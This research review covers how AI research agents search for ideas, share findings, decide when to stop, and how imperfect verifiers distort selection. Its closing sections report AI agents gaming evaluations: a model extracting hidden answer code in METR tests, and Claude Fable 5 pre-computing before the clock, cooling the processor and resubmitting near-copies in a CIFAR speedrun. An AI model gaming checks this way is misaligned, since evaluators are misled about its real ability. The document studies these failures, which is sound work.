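*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. It measured how varied each agent's first five ideas were by the types of model the agent planned to train. Agents built on the three stronger language models planned 3.5 distinct types on average, compared with 2.8 for those built on the three weaker ones. This correlation does not show that variety causes success, because a more capable language model might both know more methods and win more medals.

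The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs per competition and two search procedures. Some agents got the usual prompt, which encourages variety, and others got a prompt asking for similar ideas. With the second prompt, the share of competitions in which agents tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of runs that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search procedure and by 8.4 with the other.

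About half of that drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. Agents asked for similar ideas repeatedly tried to train the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Much of the benefit of variety in this experiment thus came from having alternatives when the agent couldn't carry out an idea. The experiment varied ideas within a run, so it is only indirect evidence about variety between parallel runs.

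Across the ten faults that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied, teams that explored more widely did not get better scores. Giving five agents five different starting ideas from human researchers didn't help either. In two further trials, agents could test only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. Their scores matched or beat the usual scores, but in a separate behavioural audit the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

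The results are compatible if variety matters most when the favourite approach may fail completely. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, the common approaches worked, and agents could improve them step by step using frequent scores. On two faults, the agents switched to preference optimisation once it performed better. Agents working on an open conjecture get less guidance, because a failed proof may not show whether the approach was wrong or just needed more work.

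### Mixing models and varying prompts

The most direct way to make attempts less alike is to use different models. Begin and colleagues tested four small models from different developers and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At the lower correlation, averaging ten attempts is equivalent to averaging 2.2 independent ones, up from 1.4 at the higher correlation. If quality is normally distributed, taking the best of ten is equivalent to taking the best of about five independent attempts, up from three. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones when the agents voted or debated.

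These gains may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when the models come from different companies and have different designs. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about 40% of the gap to human papers.

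Varying the instructions or the randomness is easier. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. They also raised the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.

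*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) notes that diversity is easy to get by accepting worse ideas, and does not settle whether more diversity produces a better best idea. The formula for the best of N gives a rough estimate of when it does. With 1,000 attempts, lowering r from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the expected best by 0.52 standard deviations, provided the overall spread stays the same. The change is worthwhile if it lowers the average attempt by less than that. With ten attempts the limit is only 0.25, so larger batches can accept a bigger drop in average quality in exchange for variety.

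### Letting agents see each other's findings

Liu and colleagues tested whether sharing findings reduces duplication in ASCollab, their network of 16 GPT-4o agents that worked with cancer data for 40 rounds. Connected agents could read an archive of accepted findings and invite each other to collaborate. In a comparison group with the same computing budget, each agent could consult only its own past work.

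Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, and Liu and colleagues had to filter out duplicates to get 25 distinct ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates. A cancer expert rated the top 25 from each group and scored the connected agents' findings higher for novelty and quality. The evidence is one expert's judgment of untested hypotheses. The design also doesn't separate the effect of reading the archive from that of collaborating.

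Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents also did worse without a shared forum. On sycophancy, the best method closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every new best model after the first 21 hours combined training by several agents. The final model scored 67.3 on the development tests, slightly above the manufacturer's own version, which scored 66.5.

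A shared record doesn't always prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that shared a log but both built the same two features within 13 minutes. In the first case, neither agent's work was in the log yet when the other chose its task. In the second, one agent had claimed the task in a note, but the other would have had to reread the note to find out. The paper's solution is a separate agent that assigns the work.

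Sharing can also spread a mistake. Suppose each of 100 isolated agents has a 10% chance of accepting a false lemma. About ten will accept it, and the other ninety can still succeed. If all 100 instead build on the first agent's conclusion, there is a 10% chance that the whole batch fails. On average, the same number of agents are affected in both cases, but isolation makes it almost certain that some agents avoid the error.

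An experiment by Begin and colleagues found that what agents share affects how often they reach the right answer. It compared betting markets, where agents saw only prices, with debates, where agents saw each other's arguments. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead, debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, debate fell to 44% and the market to 60%. Honest researchers are seldom so outnumbered by misleading ones, but a persuasive error that most agents already believe could spread in a similar way.

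Sharing notes can't correct a weakness that every copy has. Zhou and colleagues found that their four agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. A fifth copy with the same notes would probably have skipped that check too.

Discussion can narrow ideas as well. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, generated more than 10,000 research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas each set contained. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups assigned the roles of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with a diversity score of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups assigned the roles of junior researchers, although a language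 model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality.

When agents wrote down ideas separately before any discussion, their proposals started out more varied than in ordinary group discussion. This resembles the hybrid arrangement in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, where students worked alone before meeting. Agents split into subgroups disagreed for longer, but with the reasoning model o1-mini, splitting seemed to reduce diversity.

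## When do further attempts stop being worth their cost?

Varying the attempts more makes a large batch more valuable, but each extra attempt still costs money and usually adds less than the one before. A laboratory should therefore add attempts until the expected improvement in the best result from one more is worth only what that attempt costs. The examples below assume that only the best result counts, and they value results in dollars so that gains can be compared with costs.

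### A batch fixed in advance

Suppose the value of an attempt follows an exponential distribution with mean b. As in Dahan and Mendelson's model of concept testing, the Nth attempt then adds b/N to the expected value of the best result, so if each attempt costs c, the optimal number of attempts is b/c.

With a scale of $10,000 and a cost of $100 per attempt, the laboratory should run 100 attempts. The best result is worth about $51,900 on average. Subtracting the $10,000 cost of the batch leaves $41,900. The exact number of attempts matters little, since 50 would leave $40,000 and 200 would leave $38,800.

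The cost c includes checking the result. If an expert spends $400 worth of time reviewing each $100 attempt, the best number of attempts falls from 100 to 20. The scale b should include only the variation due to luck in individual runs, not the strengths and weaknesses that all copies share.

Misjudging the tail costs much more than getting N slightly wrong. If the tail follows a power law with an index of 2 and the average is still $10,000, the best number of attempts is about 1,960, which cost $196,000 and leave an average profit of $196,000. A laboratory that wrongly assumed an exponential tail would stop at 100 attempts and make only $78,700. Running 1,960 attempts when the tail is exponential would lose about $114,000.

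### Stopping when a result is good enough

A fixed batch wastes money whenever an early attempt turns out exceptionally well. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best policy for someone who pays to try options one at a time and can stop whenever they like, keeping the best result so far. Each option has a *reservation value* z, the level at which the expected improvement on z just covers the option's cost:

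c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here X is the option's uncertain value. The searcher tries options in descending order of z and stops once the best result so far exceeds the z of every remaining option.

For identical attempts, this means waiting for the first result above z. With the exponential distribution, the expected improvement is b × e^(−z/b). Setting this equal to c gives z = b × ln(b/c), or about $46,100 in the example. Each attempt has a 1% chance of exceeding z, so the search takes 100 attempts on average, the same number as in the fixed batch. The final result is worth about $4,200 more than the fixed batch's.

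| Tail and method | Average number of attempts | Average cost | Average best result | Average left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, fixed batch | 100 | $10,000 | $51,900 | $41,900 |
| Exponential, one at a time | 100 | $10,000 | $56,100 | $46,100 |
| Power law (α = 2), fixed batch | 1,960 | $196,000 | $393,000 | $196,000 |
| Power law (α = 2), one at a time | 2,500 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

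Searching one at a time leaves 10% more with the exponential tail and 27% more with the power law, but it is slow. If an attempt takes a day, the exponential search lasts 100 days on average, and one search in twenty lasts about 300 days or more. Running ten attempts a day and checking the results each evening shortens the average to about ten days and still leaves $45,800, so small batches keep nearly all of the benefit.

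Weitzman's rule also applies when the options differ, and it often favours long shots. Suppose one approach has a 50% chance of producing a result worth $50,000, another has a 10% chance of producing one worth $200,000, and each costs $5,000 to try. The safer approach has the higher average value, but its z is $40,000, compared with $150,000 for the long shot. The searcher should try the long shot first because, if it succeeds, they don't need to pay for the other.

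The rule assumes the searcher knows the distribution of each option. In that case, a run of bad luck is no reason to stop, since the next attempt is as promising as the first. In real research, failures are evidence that the problem may be too hard. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the Erdős conjectures was 5.2%, and the correlation between attempts at the same conjecture was about 0.67. Those figures imply that after one failure, the chance of success on the next attempt drops to 1.7%. If success rates follow a beta distribution, it drops to 1.0% after two failures and 0.7% after three.

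A solution would therefore have to be worth three times as much to justify a second attempt as to justify the first, and seven times as much to justify a fourth. These numbers are rough because they depend on a rough estimate of the correlation.

### The apple-picking model

In the search models above, the next attempt always has some chance of beating the best so far. An agent might instead run out of improvements it is capable of finding. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) propose a simple model of this in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, written for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

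In their model, possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach every apple. Agents can reach only a share λ of them, but they pick those more cheaply. Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

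The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only humans can reach.

An extra dollar spent on agents removes r_A times the low apples that remain. An extra dollar spent on humans removes r_H times all the apples that remain. Setting these equal gives the amount to spend on agents before switching to humans:

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

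This holds when λ × r_A is greater than r_H. Otherwise, money is better spent on people from the start. The threshold doesn't depend on the total budget, so a richer laboratory should spend all of its extra money on people.

For example, suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. The laboratory should spend about $2,600 on agents, which picks 56% of the tree. Another $2,600 would pick a further 4% of the tree if spent on agents, or 10% if spent on humans.

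In this model, agents can also replace only a limited amount of human work. Even with unlimited spending, the agents in this example pick only 60% of the tree, and humans could pick the same share for about $9,200. Running the same agents again adds nothing because the low branches are already bare, but a second team of humans would pick the same proportion of what is left as the first team did.

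Cunningham and Shetty give two different estimates of this limit for real agents in March 2026. They put agents' gains on leading algorithms at about one week of professional work in the introduction to their note, and at around a month in a later passage. They describe the month as a very loose reading of the evidence, and support the week with one researcher's estimate for a single task.

Their examples do show agents finding real but mostly modest improvements. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time needed to reach a set standard by around 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two of the contributions made with AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, while the best-known human contribution saved 21%. METR (2026)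 cautions that successes are more likely to be reported and that the size of such contributions is hard to compare with human effort.

Cunningham and Shetty also cite RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, where agents at first made faster progress than human experts but then levelled off. In a July post on measuring ability, METR (2026) still draws agents' returns as flattening sooner than humans' on most tasks, but adds this could change.

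Evidence against the model would include a second run of the same agent achieving as much as the first, or agents making equally large gains on an algorithm whether or not other agents had already worked on it. The model also predicts a burst of improvements after each new generation of AI models, followed by a slowdown, but frequent releases could hide that pattern in the overall rate of progress.

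The model is hard to test because nobody can observe the share λ directly. If an agent stalls and later improves with better software around it, we can say that the software raised λ, so the improvement doesn't count against the model. The model is testable only if researchers hold the AI model, its tools and its way of working fixed.

### Whether gains build on each other

When the algorithm being improved is one used to train AI, the gains can increase the reach of the next generation of agents. Cunningham and Shetty represent this by making reach depend on a, the total number of apples harvested so far:

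next λ = β × max(0, a − a₀)

Here a₀ is the harvest needed to build the first useful agent, β is the extra reach that each later apple provides, and f(λ) is the density of apples just above the agents' current reach. Progress continues without human effort only when β × f(λ) is greater than 1, because each extension of the agents' reach then exposes enough new apples to make the next extension larger.

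In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different model to estimate a similar condition. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though they think it has been rising. Attempts at improving AI may therefore be worth more than their immediate gains, but on this estimate the effect is too small to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power.

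### When an agent gives up too early

An agent can also stall long before it runs out of improvements it could make. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four tasks in which a program scores each solution. They compared one agent working continuously, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see each other's solutions. Each arrangement had the same budget, $40 per run for one task and $20 per run for the other three.

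The team also restarted three times. Each time, they deleted the agents' conversations and all earlier solutions except the best, then had four new agents continue from it. They call this *forgetting*.

The single agent and the separate agents levelled off on most tasks. On a programming contest problem, the four separate agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. The team with restarts finished 14% above them and 39% above the single agent. It also had the best average result on the other three tasks.

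The team both shared solutions and restarted, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. The researchers therefore continued stalled runs on the contest problem for 30 more proposals per agent. Some agents kept their history, and others restarted from the best solution so far.

| Arrangement | What happened next | Gain in best score | Cost | Cost per 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Continued | 1.6% | $6.66 | $4.16 |
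| One agent | Restarted | 4.5% | $3.44 | $0.76 |
| Four separate agents | Continued | 1.9% | $27.51 | $14.48 |
| Four separate agents | Restarted | 7.0% | $13.97 | $2.00 |
| Team of four | Continued | 1.4% | $24.67 | $17.62 |
| Team of four | Restarted | 9.2% | $15.32 | $1.67 |

Restarting produced larger gains than continuing for about half the money, partly because a long conversation makes each further step more expensive. There were only three runs of each kind, and the team's gains after restarting varied widely, so it isn't clear that restarting helps teams more than single agents.

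Long histories seem to make agents cautious. As their sessions went on, agents edited fewer lines of code and did less reasoning. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and in all but one of those turns they declared a plateau. These turns used two thirds of the money. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 processor cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and the best team run reached 1,077.

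An agent's opinion that no progress is possible is therefore a poor reason to stop. But restarts also have diminishing returns. On the contest problem, the average best score rose by 11.2% after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third.

These results show that we can't infer the best result an AI model can reach from a plateau in one long run. They do not refute the apple-picking model, because Cunningham and Shetty allow for better software as well as better AI models.

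### One long run or several short ones

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 13 research and engineering tasks, with budgets of about $60 to $1,000 per run. The method starts four agents and continues with the one that scores highest. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it gives four new agents a copy of the current agent's files but none of its conversation, then keeps only the best of the four.

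One experiment compared fork-and-flush with a single long run and with the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget. With scores on each task rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, the single run averaged 0.47, the best of four 0.54, and fork-and-flush 0.78. The rescaling makes some small differences look large. On one task, for example, the three averages were 72.59, 72.74 and 72.81 before rescaling.

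The best of four short runs had a higher average than one long run on nine of the 13 tasks, so splitting a budget often gives better results even when the runs share nothing. But on a code-breaking task, the one long run averaged 155, compared with 141 for the best of four and 145 for fork-and-flush. That task may have needed a long stretch of work on one approach.

On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately. Clearing the conversation without branching raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, and branching without clearing the conversation raised it to 0.57. Doing both raised it to 0.71, a gain of 0.26, which is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains (0.22).

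One run on a shape-packing task shows why both parts can matter. Of four fresh agents working from the same files, three stayed close to the existing solution, and the fourth switched to a very different approach. The run's final score was 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. With only one fresh agent, the run would probably have stayed close to the existing solution.

Fork-and-flush keeps all the files, while Tan and colleagues keep only the best solution. Neither experiment compares the two choices directly. Both methods need a reliable score for unfinished work, so they are harder to use on open conjectures.

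The value of extra runs also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Results varied most between runs when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard. In the exponential example, the best number of attempts is proportional to this spread, so a large batch makes most sense for problems that are hard for the model but not beyond it.

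### Dense and sparse improvements

The best way to search also depends on how often a small change helps. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 experiments per task in each of three rounds. The agents differed mainly in how they chose what to try next.

The simplest agent, a hill-climber that keeps a change only if it raises the score, had an average improvement of 0.192 on the benchmark's scale. The most elaborate agent, which searches a branching tree of solutions, averaged 0.193. The hill-climber ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but near the bottom on tasks where they rarely did. The amount of text the agents processed, which determines much of their cost, did not correlate with their results.

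The researchers then built an agent that starts as a hill-climber and switches to as many as three separate lines of work if its score rises by no more than 0.0005 per experiment over the last 50 experiments. It averaged 0.208, the highest of all. But Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, and one of its settings uses measurements from those earlier runs. Its lead is also small, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

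The agent's rule for switching approaches is similar to the rule for ending a batch, since both depend on whether recent gains are large enough to justify continuing. But when a search stalls, the agent tries a new approach before giving up.

A laboratory can also stop individual runs early. In *successive halving*, a method that Cai and colleagues compare with their own, many runs start with little computing time and only the better half continue at each stage. With 64 hours of computing, a laboratory could give 16 runs one hour each, the best eight another two hours, the best four another four, and the best two another eight. The last two runs would get 15 hours each, almost as much as the 16 hours each run would get if the laboratory started only four and ran them all to the end.

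Successive halving works only if early progress predicts the final result. In Zou and colleagues' data, runs on the dense tasks that improved on the starting point sooner tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.44 between the time of the first improvement and the final result. Part of this correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty. On the sparse tasks the correlation was 0.02, so stopping slow starters there could easily discard the run that would have finished best.

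## What happens to the chosen result when the checker makes mistakes?

Early stopping, restarts and branching all depend on a checker, either a score or a test, to choose which result to keep. If the checker makes mistakes, a larger batch contains more good results but also more bad ones that look good. The quality of the chosen result then depends on how often the checker is wrong and how large its worst errors are.

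### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each result. Its precision depends on the share of attempts that are good (the *base rate*), the share of good results it accepts (its *sensitivity*), and the share of bad results it accepts (its false positive rate).

Take 10,000 attempts with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The verifier accepts 90 of the 100 good results and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted results are good, or about 15%. In general,

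precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

This verifier judges 95% of all results correctly, but most of the results it accepts are bad because bad results are much more common than good ones. Catching every good result would raise precision, the share of accepted results that are good, only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.9% would raise precision to 50%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise precision to 90%. Experts can measure precision directly by checking a whole batch of accepted results, as in some recent mathematics.

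A laboratory can often lower the false positive rate by raising the pass mark, but it then rejects more good results too. Suppose the verifier's scores for good and bad results follow two bell curves of equal width, with the overlap that produces the error rates above. If the laboratory raises the pass mark until only 0.1% of bad results pass, sensitivity falls to 43% and precision rises to 81%. It then needs about 187 attempts for each accepted result instead of 17, so a strict pass mark makes sense only when the laboratory can easily run that many attempts.

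*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports this trade-off in data from agents that fix software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through a language model lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. The paper's planning method, which chooses a pass mark from a small labelled sample, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter filter for four or more.

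### Why retrying does not help

Retrying until a result passes doesn't make up for a weak verifier if every attempt at a problem has the same chance of being good. A result accepted on the hundredth attempt is then no more likely to be good than one accepted on the first. In the example, an accepted result has a 15% chance of being good, however many attempts it took.

Let *s* be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts, here 5.85%. The chance that N attempts end with a good accepted result is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, multiplied by precision:

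P(chosen result is good) = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted results, and it also holds for one that stops at the first accepted result.

| Attempts (N) | At least one attempt is good | Verifier accepts something | Chosen result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
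| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 15.4% |

After a thousand attempts the batch almost certainly contains a good result, but the laboratory still has only a 15% chance of choosing one. Real selection methods show similar gaps. Iyengar reports that on the MATH problems, the most common answer among Llama-3-8B's attempts was correct about 43% of the time regardless of the number of attempts, although coverage reached 98%.

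When problems differ in difficulty, results accepted after many rejections are especially suspect. Suppose attempts succeed 50% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier as before. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, the result has an 86% chance of being good, because the problem is probably easy. The chance falls to 50% if the first acceptance comes on the fifth attempt, and to 19% if it comes on the tenth.

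Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?* when human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the solutions accepted after two attempts, 28% were wrong, compared with 35% after three or four attempts and 49% after five to eight. They suggest that many accepted solutions were lucky guesses, with the right answer but faulty reasoning. Two language models that rechecked the same solutions found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group, so a laboratory that relied on them would have greatly overestimated its precision.

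### Experiments with weak tests

Most studies of choosing the best of N outputs assume an accurate verifier, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), although unit tests can miss unusual cases. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied imperfect verifiers using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The tests supplied with each set served as the verifier, and a much larger group of hidden tests checked whether accepted programs were correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

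Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the hidden ones. For several weak models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so retrying could never bring those models up to GPT-4o's level, even if computing were free. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written. For example, they followed the requested naming style less closely.

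The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, before counting computing costs. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

The mixture of easy and hard problems above explains why the limit is so low. With a penalty of 4 for accepting a bad result, accepting a result is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being good. That chance is 86% on the first attempt, just over 80% on the second and 72% on the third, so it is best to stop after two failures.

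The tasks were small coding problems, the models dated from 2024, and most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Precision also fell much more gradually for some models than for others, and the researchers could not identify why. The ceiling itself does not depend on the models, because it arises whenever the false positive rate is above zero and further attempts do not change that rate.

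Iyengar later compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a strong one. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two measures have different denominators. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. A verifier's error rates can change with the model, so a laboratory that upgrades its model should measure them again.

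### The optimizer's curse

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the laboratory keeps the result with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every score is right on average, the top-scored option is on average worse than its score, because options with errors that raise their scores are more likely to rank first.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 worthless options, the average shortfall is 3.24. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction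 to some of their paper's other figures.

Suppose now that quality varies as much as error does. Both are normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, they are independent, and the score is their sum. A high score is then equally likely to owe its height to either part. On average, half of a result's lead over the average score is real:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error) = score / 2

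| Attempts | Top score | True quality of the top-scored result | Best quality in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this case, the chosen result still improves as the batch grows, but more slowly than it would without scoring errors. Choosing from 1,000 attempts by these scores gives the same expected quality as choosing from about 55 with error-free scores. The top score also overstates the chosen result's quality by more as the batch grows, from 1.09 points at ten attempts to 2.72 at 10,000, so someone who tracks only the top score will think progress is twice as fast as it is.

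### Heavy-tailed errors

When the checker makes mistakes, requiring a higher score does not always improve the chosen result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected results falls back to the average for all results as the required score rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

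If scores are measured in standard deviations of quality above the average, an average attempt needs an error above 100 to score above 100, and an attempt two standard deviations better needs an error above 98. If errors follow a power law with a tail index of 2, an error above 98 is only (100/98)², or 1.04, times as likely as one above 100. The better attempt therefore has almost no advantage, and an attempt that scores above 100 is nearly always one of ordinary quality with a huge error.

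With exponential errors that average 1, the better attempt is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pass, whatever the required score. With normal errors, its advantage grows as the required score rises. The next table shows the expected quality of the top-scored result when quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of errors | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.5 | 3.9 |
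| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power law, α = 2, minimum 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

When the checker's errors follow the power law, the chosen result from 10,000 attempts is hardly better than one picked at random, and worse than the chosen result from 100. If quality follows the power law instead and errors are normal, selection becomes almost perfect, because the top result is typically worth over a hundred times the minimum and the error in its score is tiny by comparison. A heavy tail in quality therefore makes the exceptional results in a large search both better and easier to recognise.

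Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are language models trained to score other models' answers. One model's scores for ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed, and a deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors are thin-tailed, at least in those two models. But the theorems about selection assume that error and quality are independent, which the researchers think is probably untrue of real errors. Human estimates of value may be worse, because raters' errors can be heavy-tailed.

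### When the top score comes from an exploit

A maximum score rules out enormous scoring errors, but a flaw in the test can still put a worthless result at the top. Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw to get full marks, and no other attempt gets full marks. The chance that the top result is an exploit is 9.5% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. Agents increase this risk when they deliberately look for such flaws or share them with one another.

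METR ran into this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any gain from exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

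| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same model and the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts can also skew the estimate, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

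In one disputed speed record, an audit removed roughly 30% of the best run's apparent gain. Programmers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on *CIFAR-10*, a set of small labelled pictures, in the shortest time on one graphics processor. The research group Fulcrum gave Claude Fable 5 five runs at beating the record of 1.98 seconds. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the scoring system put Fable's overall improvement at 22.0%, but that figure included exploits and came from a slightly different timing set-up. The best run, as originally submitted, would have been credited with 1.766 seconds, a gain of about 11%. Fulcrum removed the exploits from that run, ran the program 200 times and measured a gain of 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds.

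The real part of the improvement came from training on smaller versions of the pictures first, a known technique that nobody had used in this contest. The exploits included doing some of the work before the clock started and letting the processor cool for 60 seconds before the timed part. In some runs the agent also resubmitted programs repeatedly to try to get a faster machine, in one case for about 60 rounds.

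The gain from that last tactic comes entirely from the optimizer's curse, since the program never improves. If measurement errors are normal, the best of 60 timings beats the program's true average by about 2.3 standard deviations. The scoring system averaged all timings of identical code to prevent this. One run avoided the averaging by submitting trivially different copies, each of which counted as a new program with its own chance of a lucky time.

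METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists the 1.828-second time as an unacknowledged claim, with caveats about gaming. Fulcrum's audit suggests that a real improvement is likely, but the contest has not accepted the record.

### Does a stricter check lead to better discoveries?

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether replacing a weak verifier that lets bad results through with a stricter one improves the results. They fixed their criteria before collecting the main data. The test covered two domains. In factory scheduling, a rule decides which order to process next. In the second domain, which used the routes of Beijing taxis, a rule decides how much computing work each vehicle hands to roadside computers.

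Each domain had 100 paired trials. A small language model proposed 20 rules, and a random generator proposed another 20. Three verifiers then screened the same proposals. The weak one made minimal checks, the standard one checked all the constraints, and the strict one added a stress test. The passing rule with the best training score from each set was then evaluated once on fresh data.

The hypothesis that stricter verification widens the lead of the language model's rules over random ones failed in both domains. In scheduling, the lead was 0.28 points under the weak and standard verifiers and 0.38 under the strict one, but that increase could easily be chance. In the taxi domain, the lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 under the strict verifier, which is unlikely to be chance.

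A verifier can affect the outcome only if it changes which rule wins. The weak and standard verifiers picked the same rule in all 100 scheduling trials and in 99 of the taxi trials, so the experiment provides little basis for comparing them. The strict verifier changed the winner in 14 scheduling trials and improved it in 10 of those. In the taxi domain, it changed the winner in 23 trials and improved it in only one. In another of those trials, it rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on fresh data and accepted one that scored zero.

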